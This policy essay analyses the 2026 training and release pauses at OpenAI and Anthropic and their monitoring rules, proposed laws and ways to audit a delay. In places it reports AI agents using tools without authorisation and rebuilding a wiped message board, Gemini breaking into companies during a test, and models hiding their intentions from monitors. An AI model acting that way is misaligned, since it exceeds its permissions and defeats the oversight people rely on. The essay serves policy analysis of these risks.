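| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns | Reported 28 September | Not public | Open-ended |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | No incident, according to Amodei | Disclosed 26 October | Not public; Amodei announced the dates | At least six weeks |
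| Anthropic tries a 14-day wait | Fear of runaway self-improvement | Announced 30 November | Not public; Amodei announced it | 14 days per model |

| Decision | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | General release | Limited access | Not public | METR tested the model, not the decision |
| Code and internet use | Frontier models' use of tools in research clusters | Work that OpenAI had reviewed | Review of each project | METR studied the incident |
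| RL and Astra | RL for upcoming models, the largest run and some Astra work | Smaller runs and work that met the new standards | Working safeguards and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI promised outside tests of Astra |
| Riskier RL environments | Those environments and external cybersecurity tests | Other training | Not public | None published |
| Most capable models | Training and evaluation | Not specified | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards | None published |
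| GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned October release | Access to GPT-6 Astra | Not public | None published |
| Pretraining | The start of one run | Other research and some releases | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | METR had access, but no published check of the dates |
| 14-day wait | Use of the new model to improve later ones | Safety, security and alignment work | The end of the 14 days | None published |

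The companies usually stopped one activity and continued others, so the word "pause" can exaggerate what they did. The largest gap in the record is who made the decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies write down, before acting, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Outsiders could then tell whether a chief executive had started a pause or had only announced one that others had demanded.

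### Seen in May, understood in July

OpenAI could have acted sooner, because its engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand it until an audit in July. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 40% in two months. A company that takes two months to interpret a warning may be dealing with more capable agents by the time it responds.

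OpenAI's first repair also failed. The company rebuilt the service that the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built another board within days of the evaluations restarting. A fix that looks complete while everything is switched off may fail once the agents are active again, which is a good reason to restart with small runs, as OpenAI did in August.

OpenAI's new monitoring system checks a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. Other AI systems investigate anything suspicious, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests a serious security violation and staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A rule that required proof of danger would let the agents continue while people argued about the evidence.

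In the September incident described in the forecasting section, OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after a person began reviewing the alert. If the August rule applied, it did so about two hours late.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that monitoring also requires 20% more computing power. Help Net Security specifies that the 20% applies to the computing power used to run the monitored models, so if those models accounted for half of the computing power OpenAI uses to run all its models, the total would rise by about 10%. OpenAI's own research in 2025 found that a model that detects monitoring can learn to hide its intentions in its written reasoning. Brockman has added that advanced models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Checking models' internal activity may help with both problems, but OpenAI will have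 to keep testing whether it does.

### Did rules or leaders decide?

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the clearest case of a company applying a published rule. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold in advance, and it tightened its controls when it could no longer rule out that Astra would reach it. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. The threshold determined which safeguards the model needed but did not prevent its release, which began two days later with a public version that refused advanced hacking requests.

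Even this case depended heavily on judgement. OpenAI does not appear to have had a rule that set the RL pause at two weeks, and it also gave the Hugging Face incident as a reason. Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. That promise states a general intention without specifying what would trigger a pause.

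It was also unclear who was applying the framework. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Specialists in separate groups may understand their own risks better, but somebody still has to judge the combined risk of a model that is slightly worrying in all three areas.

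Anthropic's pretraining delay looks more like a decision by its leaders than a step its safety framework required. They thought the next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment than the company had. They had only recently chosen that standard, so nobody could have predicted the delay from the framework. Neither of the two situations in which the framework promises a delay seems to have arisen, and the company disclosed the delay two weeks before announcing that it had crossed its research threshold.

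The 14-day wait is a clear rule, but Anthropic chose the number and can change it. The other decisions followed incidents or internal warnings. This suggests that leaders held models back in 2026 more at their own discretion, often after an embarrassing incident, than because of thresholds set in advance.

This partly supports giving companies discretion. A framework written mainly for public releases would have missed dangers in training and testing, as Altman has acknowledged. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended dropping the old pledge to pause by saying that promises to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Within the year, Anthropic still delayed a model alone, which was more than its own rules required.

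But the cases are a biased sample, because leaders often announce a decision to hold a model back, whereas they may tell nobody when they overrule a warning and continue. These eight decisions to hold back therefore can't show how often leaders choose caution when they have discretion.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper written before these cases, proposes a scheme that depends less on discretion. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They all analyse the danger and add protections, and work restarts only when it meets safety thresholds. In 2026, a weaker form of the notification step was useful when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own incidents. But no agreement required the other companies to pause, and the two that paused set their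 own conditions for restarting.

### How the leaders' positions moved

In June 2026, Anthropic was willing to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches considered this a safe pledge because at least one rival was bound to refuse. By 30 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a letter about pacing AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter's request that the American government support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and governance tools.

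Critics called the letter naive about China and suspected the companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Others asked why the signatories wanted Washington to stop work that their own companies could stop. That objection is fair against the chief executives who signed but much weaker against junior researchers, who can't halt a training run. Altman answered it more directly in August, when he said OpenAI would act alone until the industry agreed on shared standards.

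In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind in September. AI had been progressing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that more capable agents with the same faults could cause catastrophic damage within six to 12 months. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, but he argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

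He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to only the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that letting in outside evaluators is not the same as slowing down. It compares the essay with the warnings of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, and finds that the two men agree on the problem but propose different solutions.

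Altman quickly agreed and matched the promise on evaluators. On 14 September, two days after the essay, he said that pacing meant going more slowly than OpenAI could, but not stopping. OpenAI had begun to write a safety case, a documented argument that something is safe enough, before any RL run it expected to make a model much more capable. He saw no need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Amodei had warned that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Both can be right, because a company can write safety cases on its own, but rivals that agree to limit what they build might break competition law.

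On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's own delays and proposed a law. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. It proposed a series of capability thresholds, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each one. The first demonstration would focus on whether people could still monitor the model. Altman admitted that this was not a natural position for him, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

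OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *n* words that actually come next in a test. Its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the correct next word a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a 20% chance has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity is better. As models improve, perplexity stays useful longer than most benchmarks because a model cannot reach a perfect score on ordinary text.

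Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a threshold for danger, though. Researchers can't use it to tell which skills a model will have, and RL can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Companies would also need to use the same secret test text and count words the same way, or their figures would not be comparable. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would help, but the thresholds would then depend heavily on those evaluations.

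OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. It did not specify what evidence would lead it to give up building superintelligence, and neither did Amodei when he promised to stop if he came to think safe AI was impossible. The leaders' actions changed less than their language. In three months Anthropic went from accepting observers to delaying a training run, while OpenAI had already paused training before Amodei's first essay.

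### Google kept releasing models

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan. Google claimed that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents.

Google had received similar warnings. In September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about the matter, it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a security test in May. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google executive, also said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Demis Hassabis supported the direction of Amodei's September proposal but thought the details still needed work.

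Google does not appear to have announced a comparable pause, but this does not prove that it was less careful, since it could have delayed a training run without announcing it. Anthropic had to describe its delay as a business risk because it was about to sell shares. Outsiders can also learn little about a company's current training from its steady releases.

### Can anyone check a delay?

Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot audit the delay, because they never saw the original November date and may not see pretraining start. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic might have just finished pretraining several models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, which would make the "delay" part of its normal cycle.

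Anthropic could be liable for a false statement in the prospectus, which gives some protection against outright invention. Another commenter expects that an employee would expose a fake pause. Neither safeguard works well if the original schedule was optimistic. If Anthropic had planned to start in November but was unlikely to be ready until December, the actual delay from starting in January would be a few weeks.

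Embedded evaluators could settle this. Under Amodei's proposal, they would have desks, access badges and company computers, could talk to staff directly, and would see roughly what the internal risk teams see. They could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. To check the delay, an evaluator would need a training schedule written before the decision and records of how Anthropic used its chips in November and December. Those records would show whether the company had moved the chips to other work on capabilities.

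Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. The arrangement has limits, because readers of METR's first report could not see much of its decisive evidence. A short statement of when the run was due and when it began would reveal fewer secrets than a study of research speed, so Anthropic would have less reason to redact it.

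The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the essay is poor evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. Investors had also known about the delay for a month.

### Who decides when a pause ends

Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January. Anthropic profits from restarting and also decides whether it is satisfied, which weakens the condition. OpenAI's requirement in August for more evidence of alignment was just as open-ended.

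Anthropic has described its work in more detail than its goal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and began to replace outside software with its own. Before adding major new algorithms to training, it also assesses whether they would make models less safe or harder to monitor. These steps are useful, but the number of issues fixed doesn't show how many remain.

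A company could estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by having two teams search separately. If one finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists, there are probably about 100 × 80 / 40 = 200 in total. The teams have found 140 different flaws, so about 60 remain. If both teams use the same AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. Even so, a condition such as "fewer than ten serious flaws left, by an outside team's estimate" would be much harder to reinterpret than "satisfied".

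### What rivals gain

Both companies acknowledge a commercial cost. OpenAI calls the cost of its September pause "real", and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's delays "costly". Neither company has published enough figures for an outsider to check the cost.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic gets there first, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping would then make a good outcome less likely. The same reasoning can justify a short delay, however. Let *p* be Anthropic's chance of being first without a delay, *d* the amount by which the delay lowers that chance, and *g* the amount by which it raises the chance of a good outcome if Anthropic is still first. The delay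 is worthwhile if

*g* > 0.2 × *d* / (*p* − *d*).

If *p* is 50%, a delay that lowers Anthropic's chance of being first by five percentage points only has to make the company's own AI about 2.2 points safer to be worthwhile. A delay that lowers that chance by 25 points would have to make the AI 20 points safer, which would mean removing all of the remaining risk. Leaders who accept these numbers should therefore choose short delays and refuse long ones.

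The weak point is the gap between 80% and 60%. Each company may believe it is the safest, and if they all reason this way, none will agree to a long pause. An outside evaluator who compared the companies could test that belief better than any chief executive can.

Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If he is right, rivals gain little, but society also gets little extra time. The delay's main value would then be better protected weights and a better aligned model. A company can get these benefits on its own, even if the delay doesn't slow progress.

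### The proposed law

A law could reduce the advantage a less careful rival gains when another company pauses. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept evaluators on its own but wants most other pacing measures to apply to the whole industry. The delay described in the prospectus is a partial exception.

Amodei's proposed law has five parts. Companies would assess risks, submit to testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and let evaluators work inside the company. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend that period. The government could also block the training or use of a model if its safeguards were inadequate for its capabilities. States could add stricter rules in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.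 Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both state rules and liability.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait, and he prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He also thinks the US should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a full pause because he fears that an authoritarian state could build advanced AI first.

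A wait is easier to enforce than a judgement about safety, because an evaluator can check dates and computer records. But Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work, and a similar exemption would still give a company an incentive to classify capability research as safety work. The company could also release a series of slightly improved models, none of which counts as "significantly" more capable than the one before. Regulators could counter this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full wait.

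Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to shape the rules to exclude smaller competitors. To constrain officials, Amodei proposes a defined administrative process for any decision to block a model. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so poor, but he would still rather give a government that power than let companies weigh risks to the public against their own profits.
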